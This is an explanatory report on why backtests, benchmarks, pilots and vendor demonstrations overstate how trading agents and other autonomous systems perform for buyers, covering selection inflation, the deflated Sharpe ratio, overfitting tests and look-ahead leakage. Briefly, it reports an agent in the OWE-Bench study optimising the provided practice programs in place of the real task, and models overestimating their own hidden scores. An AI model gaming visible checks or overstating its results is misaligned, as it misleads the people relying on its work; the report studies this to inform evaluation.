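# Why backtests and demonstrations overstate how autonomous systems perform for buyers

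## What vendors show and what buyers receive

An autonomous system is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Companies sell such systems to trade securities, write software, answer customers, move goods around warehouses and drive cars. Buyers usually have to decide whether to buy before the system has done any of their own work, so they rely on results from the seller, such as a simulated trading record or a score on a standard test.

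Buyers often get less than these results suggest. The deployment gap is the reported result minus the result the buyer gets, measured on the same scale. Deployment means use on the buyer's own tasks and under the buyer's conditions. If a vendor reports that its service agent resolves 80% of customer requests, and a buyer who counts the same way finds that it resolves 60% of theirs, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap can be negative if the test is harder than the buyer's work.

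The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same problem an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong test scores often brought no reliable benefit. These cases show that the problem occurs across industries, but they can't show how common it is.

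### The forms of evidence

A backtest simulates how a system would have performed on past data. Most backtests come from finance. They can show what a fixed set of trading rules would have earned over one period of history, given assumed fees and prices, but not that the rules will earn anything next year.

In a simulator run, software generates the conditions instead of replaying them. Developers of robots and driverless cars can use one to put a system through thousands of rare or dangerous situations, but the results cover only situations that the simulator contains, and physical equipment adds others. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that learning agents' performance dropped at each step as training moved from simulation to images from a real camera and then to the full physical system. A UN forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. The rules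 require manufacturers to run track tests and real-world trials as well as simulations, show that their virtual tools are credible, and keep monitoring the vehicles afterwards, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, and two models can differ clearly on a benchmark's questions without differing clearly on similar ones. A buyer's tasks may not resemble the questions at all, in which case neither number applies.

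A demonstration is a live or recorded showing of a system performing tasks that the vendor chose. Unless someone staged the demonstration or helped the system, it shows that the system could do the task at least once, but not how often it fails.

Customer case studies describe real workplaces, but they usually come from an interested party. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looked at agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and noted that most of the published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Results also depend on preparation. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent roughly two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched a support agent for fans. A club that buys the same agent without that preparation shouldn't expect the same result.

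A pilot is a limited trial inside the buyer's organisation, so it provides the earliest evidence of how a system performs on the buyer's own tasks. But pilots are small, and hand-picked users or close attention from the vendor's engineers can make a trial succeed when the system would fail in ordinary use. Many pilots are never expanded. Lorica reports that at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, 88% of AI proofs of concept never went into wide use.

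Records from live use come closest to what a buyer wants to know. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, published such a record for trading agents on their own laboratory's platforms. Over four days in August 2026, the agents on one platform made money on 41% of completed trades, against 50% for a matched sample of retail traders. Over a week, 15% of the active agents made a profit, against 53% of the retail accounts. However, most of these agents traded simulated money at live prices, and the software filled their orders with no slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get), so real trading would probably have gone worse. Live records also become outdated. NIST (2026) gives two reasons for measuring systems after deployment: to confirm that they work as expected in real use, and to catch drift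 and unforeseen outputs.

### In-sample, out-of-sample and the Sharpe ratio

Data used to build or choose a system are called in-sample, and all other data are out-of-sample. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calls a backtest realistic when in-sample and out-of-sample performance are consistent, and explains how easily they can differ. One popular strategy buys a stock whenever its average price over a short recent window exceeds its average over a longer one. A researcher can try every pair of window lengths on ten years of prices and keep the most profitable pair. Some pair will be the most profitable even if the pattern is meaningless. The strategy is overfitted if that pair won by fitting accidents of those ten years that will not recur.

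Software agents overfit too. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks for AI agents, includes a task to speed up MicroPython, a program that runs other programs, and provides practice programs to test against. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of MicroPython itself, and it measured its progress only on those programs.

Language models blur the line between the two kinds of data. A model trained on news from 2024 has 2024 in its sample, even if the people who built the trading system never used that year's prices. Only a test period after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, keeps the outcomes out of the model's memory. Buyers take that date on trust. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, points out that a vendor's cutoff is a claim about training history that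 nobody outside the vendor has verified.

Traders usually report performance as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of the returns. Suppose a strategy earns 0.9% a month on average while government bills pay 0.4%, and its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The monthly ratio is (0.9 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.25. Multiplying this by √12, for the 12 months in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 0.87.

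That estimate is very noisy. Under the standard approximation that Bailey and colleagues use, one-year estimates for a strategy whose true ratio is zero scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Such a strategy would reach 0.87 or better by luck about one year in five, even before anyone has picked among versions. One-year tests are normal. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models and found a median test window of 12 months. Trading costs can matter as much as luck. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year rerun of TradingAgents on five stocks, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after. In Zhang's audit, 51% of the trading tests deducted no costs.

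### Where the gap comes from

Six causes account for most of what the rest of the evidence describes.

- Vendors try many versions and report the best. Part of the best score is luck, and this part, called selection inflation, grows with the trial count, the number of versions or settings tried.
- Leakage gives the system information during a test that it would not have in real use. One trading study, FinCon, drew its portfolios only from stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, which nobody could have known when the test period began.
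- Vendors report the tests that went well and leave out the others.
- The grader, meaning the program or person that decides whether a task counts as done, passes work that a customer would send back.
- People help the system out of sight.
- Conditions change. The buyer's data, equipment, users and rules differ from those of the test.

Cole and colleagues measured one part of this under controlled conditions. They gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks, most with example cases that the agents could test against, then scored the finished work by the same rule on the examples and on hidden cases. On the 21 tasks that allowed this comparison, scores were 18 points higher on the examples. The difference was about 11 points where the hidden cases resembled the examples and about 24 where they were designed to differ. They call this difference the deployment gap, a narrower use of the term than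 this report's because their study involved no buyers. They excluded tasks that leading models already did well, so the figures may not hold for ordinary engineering work.

The causes overlap, so adding up separate estimates of their effects can count the same failure twice. Suppose a system passes 80 tasks out of 100. A stricter grader would fail 15 of those 80, and removing leaked answers would turn 20 of them into failures. If ten tasks belong to both groups, fixing both problems removes 25 passes and leaves 55, whereas adding the two corrections would have left 45.

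Causes can also interact. How much a vendor gains by choosing the best version depends on how far the customer's conditions differ from the test. In *OWE-Bench*, taking the best of eight attempts at each task added 14 to 18 points to the average for the seven strongest models, but identifying the best attempt requires hidden scores that a user doesn't have. Picking by the example scores kept about half of the gain across all models, and the share fell as the examples became a worse guide to the hidden cases. On a task about detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every submission scored perfectly on the example data, so those scores couldn't be used to choose between them.

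Sometimes the shortfalls multiply. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors used AI scribes, which draft notes by listening to the consultation, in only 30–34% of visits. At that rate, saving a minute per use would save an average of about twenty seconds per visit, before subtracting the time spent correcting the drafts.

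### False claims, selected claims and results that do not transfer

A gap between what a vendor shows and what a buyer receives isn't enough to establish what the vendor did. If a company says that its robot works alone while an employee steers it from another room, the claim is false. Selective claims are harder to object to because each one is true. IBM publicised agreement as high as 96% between its cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, and a panel of specialists on lung cancer cases. A later Korean study, which Lobentanzer cites alongside that figure, found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer under a strict definition. Both figures can be correct, and the 47-point difference doesn't measure a deployment gap because the studies covered different diseases. But a hospital that read only the lung cancer figure would still have formed the wrong idea of the product.

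Even an honest, complete result can fail to hold in a different setting. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote one component of an image-recognition model to run faster. The new component was substantially faster when timed alone, but it slowed down the full model once installed. This happened because the isolated test had included the time spent loading fresh inputs from memory, and the full model handled memory differently.

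The software company Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays got 0.63. The deployment gap of 0.13 to 0.20 is real, but a buyer can't tell from these scores alone whether Epic chose a flattering way to evaluate the model or the model works less well in other hospitals.

Much of the selection involves no intent to deceive. FinMem, a paper on a trading agent, set the agent's appetite for risk by picking the setting that earned the most during the test period, and disclosed this. It also reports five runs of the system and a significance test. Xu and colleagues note that neither step corrects for the original choice. Repeat runs measure how much results vary under a chosen setting, and this setting had already been chosen for its returns on the test data. Barton and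 colleagues retracted three of their own results, including an apparent trading advantage that came from a timestamp error.

Checking one's own work offers less protection than it seems to. When Cole and colleagues had the models forecast their hidden scores, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. Half of the runs included an explicit warning that the work might not generalise, but their forecasts were just as inflated.

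Satisfied customers can also be sincerely mistaken about how much a system helps them, so their testimonials in case studies may be inaccurate. Lobentanzer reports a trial in which experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought an AI scribe had cut their paperwork time, but the researchers found no overall association between that belief and the measured change.

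### What the buyer cannot see

To correct a reported result, a buyer needs the results that the vendor didn't report. The Sharpe ratio of 0.87 from above is weak evidence of skill if it came from the only strategy the vendor ever tried. If the vendor tried ten strategies for a year each and showed the best, it is no evidence of skill, because the best of ten worthless strategies would usually do better. The buyer sees the same 0.87 in both cases. Bailey and colleagues' central complaint is that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot judge how overfit a backtest is.

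Disclosure has improved only a little since. Of the 75 papers with a trading test in Zhang's audit, 17 (23%) disclosed the size of their search or adjusted for it. Others gave a count, but it covered only repeat runs of a single configuration. In 29 of the 75, it was unclear whether the model's training cutoff came before the test period. The shares are approximate because Zhang audited one curated collection and used language models to classify the papers. These are also research papers, and researchers have more reason than sales departments to describe their methods.

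Failed runs are also hard to find. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23, although developers published plenty about features.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every vendor's figure would help a buyer estimate how well a product will perform, but not choose between products. In *OWE-Bench*, ranking the fourteen models by their example scores mostly preserved the order of their hidden scores. The exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose example scores were 35 points higher than its hidden ones, about twice the median gap for the other models. It ranked eighth on the hidden scores but would have ranked fifth on the examples, even after subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

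## Choosing the best of many backtests

When a vendor reports the best of many backtests, the selection itself inflates the result. Probability theory gives the expected inflation for any number of backtests, and therefore how well a backtest has to do before it is evidence of skill.

Bailey and colleagues compare the problem to a mail fraud. An adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The adviser writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits the predictions as before. After ten rounds, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and have no way of knowing about the other 10,230. An investor looking at one excellent backtest is in the same position if the manager doesn't mention the versions that failed.

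### How good the best worthless strategy looks

The one-year Sharpe ratios of strategies with no skill follow a roughly normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With y years of data, the standard deviation of the annual ratio shrinks to 1/√y. Testing N such strategies is like making N draws from this distribution, and reporting the best one means reporting the largest draw.

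Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. On average, one draw in N lands above Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), so the largest should land somewhere near there. It sometimes lands far above that point but rarely far below, which makes its average a little higher. To find out how much higher, Bailey and colleagues use a standard result: the largest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The curve peaks at α = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), has a scale of β = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) − α, and has a mean of α + γβ. Here e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. Substituting for α and β gives the expected best one-year ratio:

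(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

For y years of data, divide by √y.

Suppose a researcher tests 45 zero-skill strategies on five years of data. The two Φ⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so the formula gives 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 1.00 for the best of the 45. A single zero-skill strategy, chosen in advance, would reach that ratio over five years only about once in 80 attempts.

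| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Going from 10 trials to 1,000 roughly doubles the expected best ratio, and offsetting that takes more than four times as much data. Bailey and colleagues rearrange the formula to get a minimum backtest length, the number of years needed to keep the expected best of N worthless strategies down to a given ratio. With two years of data, a researcher can try only about seven versions before luck alone should produce a ratio of 1. A strategy with just seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and with one year of data the expected best ratio among 128 worthless versions is above 2.6.

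The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and real ones seldom are. Two versions of a rule that differ by a day in one setting will hold nearly the same positions, so a thousand versions may amount to far fewer independent trials. In one of their own examples, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day it bought or sold, how long it held, when it cut its losses and whether it bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, while the formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent strategies. The lower ratio still passed an ordinary significance test, which put the chance of a true ratio below zero at under 1%, even though the prices contained no pattern.

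In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) repeated this kind of search with an online tool that then tests the winning strategy on a second set of random prices. Over 400 runs, the winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 for the prices used to choose them and on zero for the new prices. In the run they illustrate, the ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18.

The expected profit from the chosen strategy can even be negative. In their earlier paper, Bailey and colleagues also simulate strategies whose accumulated profits tend to drift back to a long-run level, losing half of any deviation in about 138 observations. Versions with better backtests then tend to do worse afterwards, and the best one tends to lose money because it has probably drifted far above its long-run level.

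Selection adds the same amount to the results of a strategy with some real merit. If all N versions have a true ratio of 0.3, the best should score about 0.3 plus the amount in the table. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most backtests that beat the market by a wide margin combine a valid idea with some overfitting. They consider this mixture dangerous too, because investors who believe the inflated figure borrow too much to invest in the strategy.

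### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) turns this reasoning into a three-step test that compares a reported Sharpe ratio with what luck would produce in a search of the same size.

1. Record the Sharpe ratio of every trial. Count the trials (N) and compute the variance of their ratios (V).
2. Multiply the expected-best formula by √V. The result, SR₀, is the ratio to expect from the luckiest of N unskilled strategies.
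3. Compute how far the reported ratio, SR, exceeds SR₀, allowing for the number of returns (T) and the shape of their distribution:

Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ (kurtosis − 1) × SR²) ]

Φ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and analysts usually require at least 0.95. SR and SR₀ are calculated per period, such as daily, and are not annualized. The denominator matters most for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot. Their returns have negative skewness and high kurtosis (frequent extreme values), which both make the Sharpe ratio less reliable and lower the score.

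In *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026), an AI agent searched for strategies on five years of US share prices, with 102 recorded trials. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, and the annualised SR₀ was 1.21. Without the small correction for shape, the score is Φ((1.69 − 1.21) × √5) = Φ(1.07) = 0.86, so the strategy fails. If it had been the only one tried, SR₀ would have been zero and the score above 0.999.

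A score of 0.86 means that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.21 would show a ratio below 1.69 in 86% of five-year tests. It doesn't mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of working. This standard is stricter than a simpler correction, which multiplies the chance that a single trial would do this well by luck by the number of trials. That gives about 0.00008 × 102, or less than 1%, so the same strategy would have passed easily. The choice of correction can therefore determine whether a strategy passes, even when everyone agrees on the number of trials.

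The test also depends on which trials go into the record. If a vendor has run 100 varied trials and adds 900 near-copies of an average one, N rises tenfold, which raises the expected-best term from 2.53 to 3.26. But the copies cut the variance to a tenth, so SR₀ falls by more than half. Analysts can prevent this by grouping similar trials into clusters and counting each cluster once, but a buyer who receives only a trial count can't do that.

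### The probability of backtest overfitting

Many researchers guard against overfitting by choosing a strategy on part of their data and checking it on the part they held out. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that this is unreliable for investments. Researchers already know roughly how markets moved in the held-out years, and that knowledge can shape the design even if they never run a test on those years. A strategy can also pass by luck when the data is split only once. If it fails, the researcher can keep checking other strategies on the held-out data until one passes.

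Their alternative uses all of the data for both choosing and checking, many times over:

1. Put the returns of all N versions in a table, with a column for each version and a row for each period.
2. Cut the table into an even number of blocks of equal length, keeping the rows in date order. The authors suggest 16 blocks, which for four years of data makes each block a quarter of a year.
3. Join eight of the blocks to form a training half. The other eight form the test half.
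4. Find the version with the best Sharpe ratio in the training half, and see where it ranks among all N versions in the test half.
5. Repeat this for every possible choice of eight blocks out of 16. There are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the training winner finishes at or below the median in the test half. The calculation divides the winner's test-half rank, counting from the worst, by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω, then takes ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative below the median. If the training winner among nine versions finishes third from the bottom in the test half, ω is 3/10 and the logarithm is −0.85, so that split counts as overfitted.

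For example, with four blocks, A to D, there are six ways to choose two for training: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. When AB is the training half, CD is the test half, and another split swaps them. The two halves are always the same length, so a shorter test period can't explain a drop in performance.

If past rank had no bearing on future rank, the training winner would finish in the bottom half of the test ranking about half of the time. The paper suggests rejecting strategies when this probability is above 5%. In one of its examples the probability was 74%, and the training winner lost money in about 78% of the test halves.

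A buyer can ask for this test without asking for trade secrets, because it uses only the returns of each version, not the rules behind them. But it requires the returns of every version, including the failures. The test also measures rank instead of profit, so a strategy can reliably beat the other candidates and still lose money. And because every split comes from the same stretch of history, the test can't detect later changes in the markets.

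### An agent that searches for strategies by itself

Both corrections need an accurate count of trials, and software agents make that count larger and harder to know. An agent told to find a profitable strategy will propose one, backtest it and revise it based on the result, possibly dozens of times before its operator sees any results. The operator may assume that one request produced only one trial. If the operator runs the agent five times and keeps the best result, the count should include the trials from all five runs.

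In Gencay's study, the software keeps count of the backtests. The agent, a language model, assembles strategies from a menu of price and volume indicators and portfolio rules, and can't write its own code. Every strategy it completes goes through the same backtesting program, which records the result. The agent works only with a design period, and a later evaluation period stays hidden until the search is over. All tests deduct trading costs.

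The study used two sets of investments. The first was 453 large US companies, from which strategies could trade the 200 most heavily traded at the time. Its design period was 2017–2021 and its evaluation period was 2022–2025. The second was 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, with a design period of 2007–2016 and an evaluation period of 2017–2025.

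On the US shares, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, of which 99 were valid. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design period, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. In the evaluation period its ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% over four years, while holding the shares returned 40.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also proposed 100 strategies, of which 80 were valid. Its best had a ratio of 0.44 in the design period and lost 29% in the evaluation period. On the funds, the ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 in the design period to −0.23 in the evaluation period.

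Gencay rejected every strategy the agents discovered, but some of these rejections are more informative than others. In five shorter searches on the US shares, GPT-4.1 kept arriving at the same family of strategies. All five winners made money in the evaluation period, with returns of 26–33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59–0.70, but they failed because their deflated scores were only 0.15–0.29. They may have had some skill, which a four-year test can hardly detect. The usual measure of statistical significance is roughly the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years, and a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would take about 11 years to reach the required value of about 2.

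Some portfolios do pass the tests. Over the funds' nine-year evaluation period, the S&P 500 and an equal holding of all 39 funds both had Sharpe ratios clearly above zero. A portfolio with random weights did not pass. It still returned 23% over the same nine years, which suggests that a positive return means little by itself.

The two corrections also detected different failures. For the strategy that fell from 1.69 to 0.18, the probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, because the strategy kept outranking the other candidates across the splits, even though most of those candidates were losing money. For the agent's search on the funds, the probability was 80%, a correct warning based only on the design period.

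A search of 10,000 candidates would face a threshold about 1.5 times as high as a search of 100, if the results of both searches were equally spread out. An idea that someone writes down in advance and tests once faces almost no deflation, but it can still fail. Gencay also tested a gold-trading system that the author had already been using, with its rules fixed before the test. It gained 34% in 2007–2016 and then lost 13% in 2017–2025, when gold itself returned 257%.

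These results come from one set of indicators and two models that have since been superseded. The indicators excluded news and company accounts, so a search with more information might have found a better strategy. The companies came from a current list, which mostly omitted firms that had disappeared during the test period. Gencay argues that this makes the trading strategies look better than they were, which makes their failure more convincing. The models may also have learned about the evaluation years in training, and counting the trials doesn't correct for that.

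Gencay demonstrated the problem of leaked information with a planted strategy that had access to the next day's return, which no real trader could have. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35 in the design period and 51.5 in the evaluation period, and its deflated score was a perfect 1.00. Gencay reports that it also passed the test for backtest overfitting.

The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 35 passed because these corrections adjust for luck, and its results came from knowing future returns. The deflated Sharpe ratio subtracts what the best of many unskilled strategies would earn by chance, which is far less than 35. The overfitting test checks whether the winning strategy does worse when the blocks of data are rearranged, but a strategy that knows tomorrow's return wins in every block. Testing on new data doesn't help if the same faulty software processes them. A ratio of 35 would make any professional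 suspicious, but a strategy whose ratio rose from 0.3 to 1.5 because of a small leak would look good and could pass too. Gencay's remedy was to exclude any indicator that uses future data from the agent's options, so the agent couldn't build such a strategy.

### What happened to real strategies

Simulations can show that selection inflates backtests, but not how much it has inflated the ones people rely on. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues had unusually good data for measuring this in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016). They worked at Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms, so they could see how many backtests each user had run. They studied 888 algorithms with at least six months of out-of-sample results.

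The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest loss from a peak predicted it better. The gap between backtest and later results was also larger for algorithms that their authors had backtested more, as the theory of selection inflation predicts. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation in algorithms it hadn't trained on, and a portfolio of the algorithms it selected did significantly better than a portfolio of those with the highest backtested Sharpe ratios. So the backtests did contain some useful information, but most of it wasn't in the Sharpe ratio.

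A user who had won Quantopian's first contest explained his method on the site's forum. He searched the web for lists of stocks that had done well during the backtest period and built his algorithm around those stocks. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest, but its performance collapsed afterward.

Professionals have the same problem. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared backtests with live results for 215 rule-based strategies that 15 investment banks offered to clients. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, a fall of 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios. LeCompte points out that halving backtested ratios, as the industry usually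 does, would not have been cautious enough.

Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that performance fell by 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Complex strategies have more settings to adjust, so there are more possible versions to choose from.

In a later study, Suhonen and Lennkh examined the live results of 349 strategies from 17 banks between 2008 and 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.88, far above 0.31, on a return of only 0.80% a year. Together these figures imply a volatility of about 0.9%. That is too low for a typical single strategy, so the figures probably describe a portfolio spread across many of them, and a client who bought only one wouldn't have had that ratio.

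*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data. The study scales every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year and compares the twelve months before launch with the twelve months after. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, equivalent to a Sharpe ratio falling from 0.41 to 0.10. The Sharpe ratio before launch is much lower than in the study of 215 strategies, perhaps partly because Liu uses only the last year of each backtest, but the proportional fall is almost the same. The average return on currency strategies fell from 3.4% to −0.1%, while the return on interest-rate strategies hardly changed.

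Both studies of bank products probably understate the problem, since they include only strategies the banks launched. Liu's figures also leave out trading costs.

### Crowding, changed markets and short records

Selection or crowding could explain these declines. Crowding happens when other traders find the same pattern and compete the profit away. In that case, the backtest was right about the past, and the strategy was good until too many people used it.

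Crowding can explain only some of these failures. The strategies chosen on random prices collapsed without any other traders because, as Bailey and colleagues put it, "the effect was never there". Both causes seem to affect published research findings. McLean and Pontiff found that patterns which predict share returns weaken after academics publish them, and Liu reads this as a combination of data mining and investors learning from the research. Timing can help to separate the two, because a paper's readers can't be responsible if the pattern weakens after the researchers' data end but before anyone else can read the paper. Falck and colleagues, whose work Liu summarises, put the decline after publication at about 43% and attributed most of it to overfitting.

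However, Jensen and colleagues tested 153 return patterns across 93 countries and found that most held up on new data. Patterns that have survived scrutiny in academic journals may be sounder than the average product a bank markets.

Liu tested crowding more directly by counting how many strategies of the same type launched in the same year. Strategies from crowded years did not decline more on average. Crowding did affect how well the backtest predicted the first six months of live results, but it had no comparable effect over twelve months. The count is only a rough stand-in for the amount of money following a strategy, which Liu couldn't observe.

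Changed markets are a stronger rival explanation. Many of the 215 bank strategies went live around the financial crisis of 2008–2009, which could have hurt even good strategies. When Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before launch with the three years after, the median fall was still 62%. Mathematical Investor treats this comparison as avoiding the crisis, but it does so only partly. By LeCompte's count, 96 of the strategies launched between 2005 and 2009, and for most of those the comparison still includes the crash. The link with complexity is better evidence for overfitting, because there is no obvious reason for a crisis to hurt complicated strategies so much more than simple ones.

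Liu's results suggest that the effects of changed markets and selection partly overlap. Liu grouped the strategies by type, such as those that buy recent winners, and compared each with the average of the others in its group. After this adjustment, backtest performance barely predicted which strategies would do well. The good backtests had mostly reflected a good period for the whole group. Strategies launched after an unusually strong run for their type then declined more than those launched after a weak one, with a gap of over four percentage points between the top and bottom fifths.

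Selection can also happen between types of strategy, not just between settings of one strategy. A bank that launches whichever type has done best lately will keep launching at the wrong time, even if every backtest is accurate and nobody has tried more than one version. The deflated Sharpe ratio would miss this selection unless the trial record included the types the bank passed over. The problem resembles that of simulated strategies whose profits drift back to a long-run level, where the best past performers are most likely to disappoint.

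Short live records are a weaker explanation for the declines, but they limit what the studies can show. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios of the Quantopian algorithms varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The backtests explained 2.5%, which is poor, but the highest achievable figure may not have been very high.

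A buyer also can't conclude that the 65 bank strategies with negative live ratios were worse than the rest. If all 215 had a true ratio of 0.31, bad luck would have made about a quarter of them negative over 4.6 years, and the actual share was 30%. But luck should raise about as many results as it lowers, so if the backtests had been accurate, around half of the strategies should have matched or beaten them, and only 8% did.

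The expected-best formula gives a rough idea of how much selection could have contributed to that fall. Over a backtest of 10.7 years, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.31. A bank would need to pick the best of roughly 300 independent versions to turn a true ratio of 0.31 into a reported 1.20 by luck alone. A computer can easily run 300 backtests, but most versions of a strategy overlap, so getting 300 independent ones might require thousands of trials. Some banks may have run that many, but it seems more likely that selection combined with launches after good years and optimistic assumptions about costs. Without the banks' trial counts, nobody can tell how much of the 73% fall each cause explains.

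## Test periods the system already knows

Gencay's planted strategy passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the overfitting test because its backtest leaked the next day's return. Leaked information in a backtest usually comes from the future, and it can get in in two ways. The data may carry the wrong time, so that the system receives a headline before it was published. Or the system may use a language model trained on text written after the test period, which may reveal how the period turned out. Developers can prevent the first kind of leak by withholding every document with a later date, but that filter doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

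### News that arrives too early

The US stock market closes at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results shortly afterwards. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they pair a 16:05 headline with that day's closing price. The simulated trader then buys at 16:00 because of news that came out five minutes later.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much this matters for one simple rule, using data from January to November 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched by calendar date and trades made at closing prices, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang instead released each headline at its publication time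 and traded at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on these headlines earned 103.0 basis points each on average when matched by date and lost 8.3 when replayed by publication time. If each headline produced one trade, the other 266 trades in the date-matched test lost about 16 basis points on average, so the rule's entire profit came from trading on headlines before they were published.

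The same thing happens with other kinds of news. When Wang matched bad earnings headlines by date, stocks seemed to fall a further 0.79% relative to the market by the next day's close. Measured from the next opening, the fall was 0.08%, too small to distinguish from zero, because the price had already reacted by then.

Seeing news early is profitable only if the simulated trader can also trade at the price from before the news. In a separate experiment, Wang showed AI trading agents the evening's headlines before they decided what to trade, but still filled their orders at the next opening. The agents' returns didn't measurably improve. So the effect of an error in the dates can range from harmless to accounting for all of a backtest's profit, depending on when the software fills orders.

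Checks for this kind of leak can fail too. Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replaces all data after a chosen day with random values and checks whether the agent's information up to that day stays the same. Wang tested this check by planting four kinds of leak. In the 2026 data, it missed 12 of 16 planted leaks because the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day and none of the chosen days fell on a decision day. After Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks across three test periods.

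A list of stocks can contain information about the future even if every headline in the test is dated correctly. The benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list consists of companies that stayed large.

### What the model remembers

A model that has memorized the test period would still pass Wang's check for early data, because the check covers only the data given to the agent during the test. To measure memory directly, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing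 the more common direction. For moves after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

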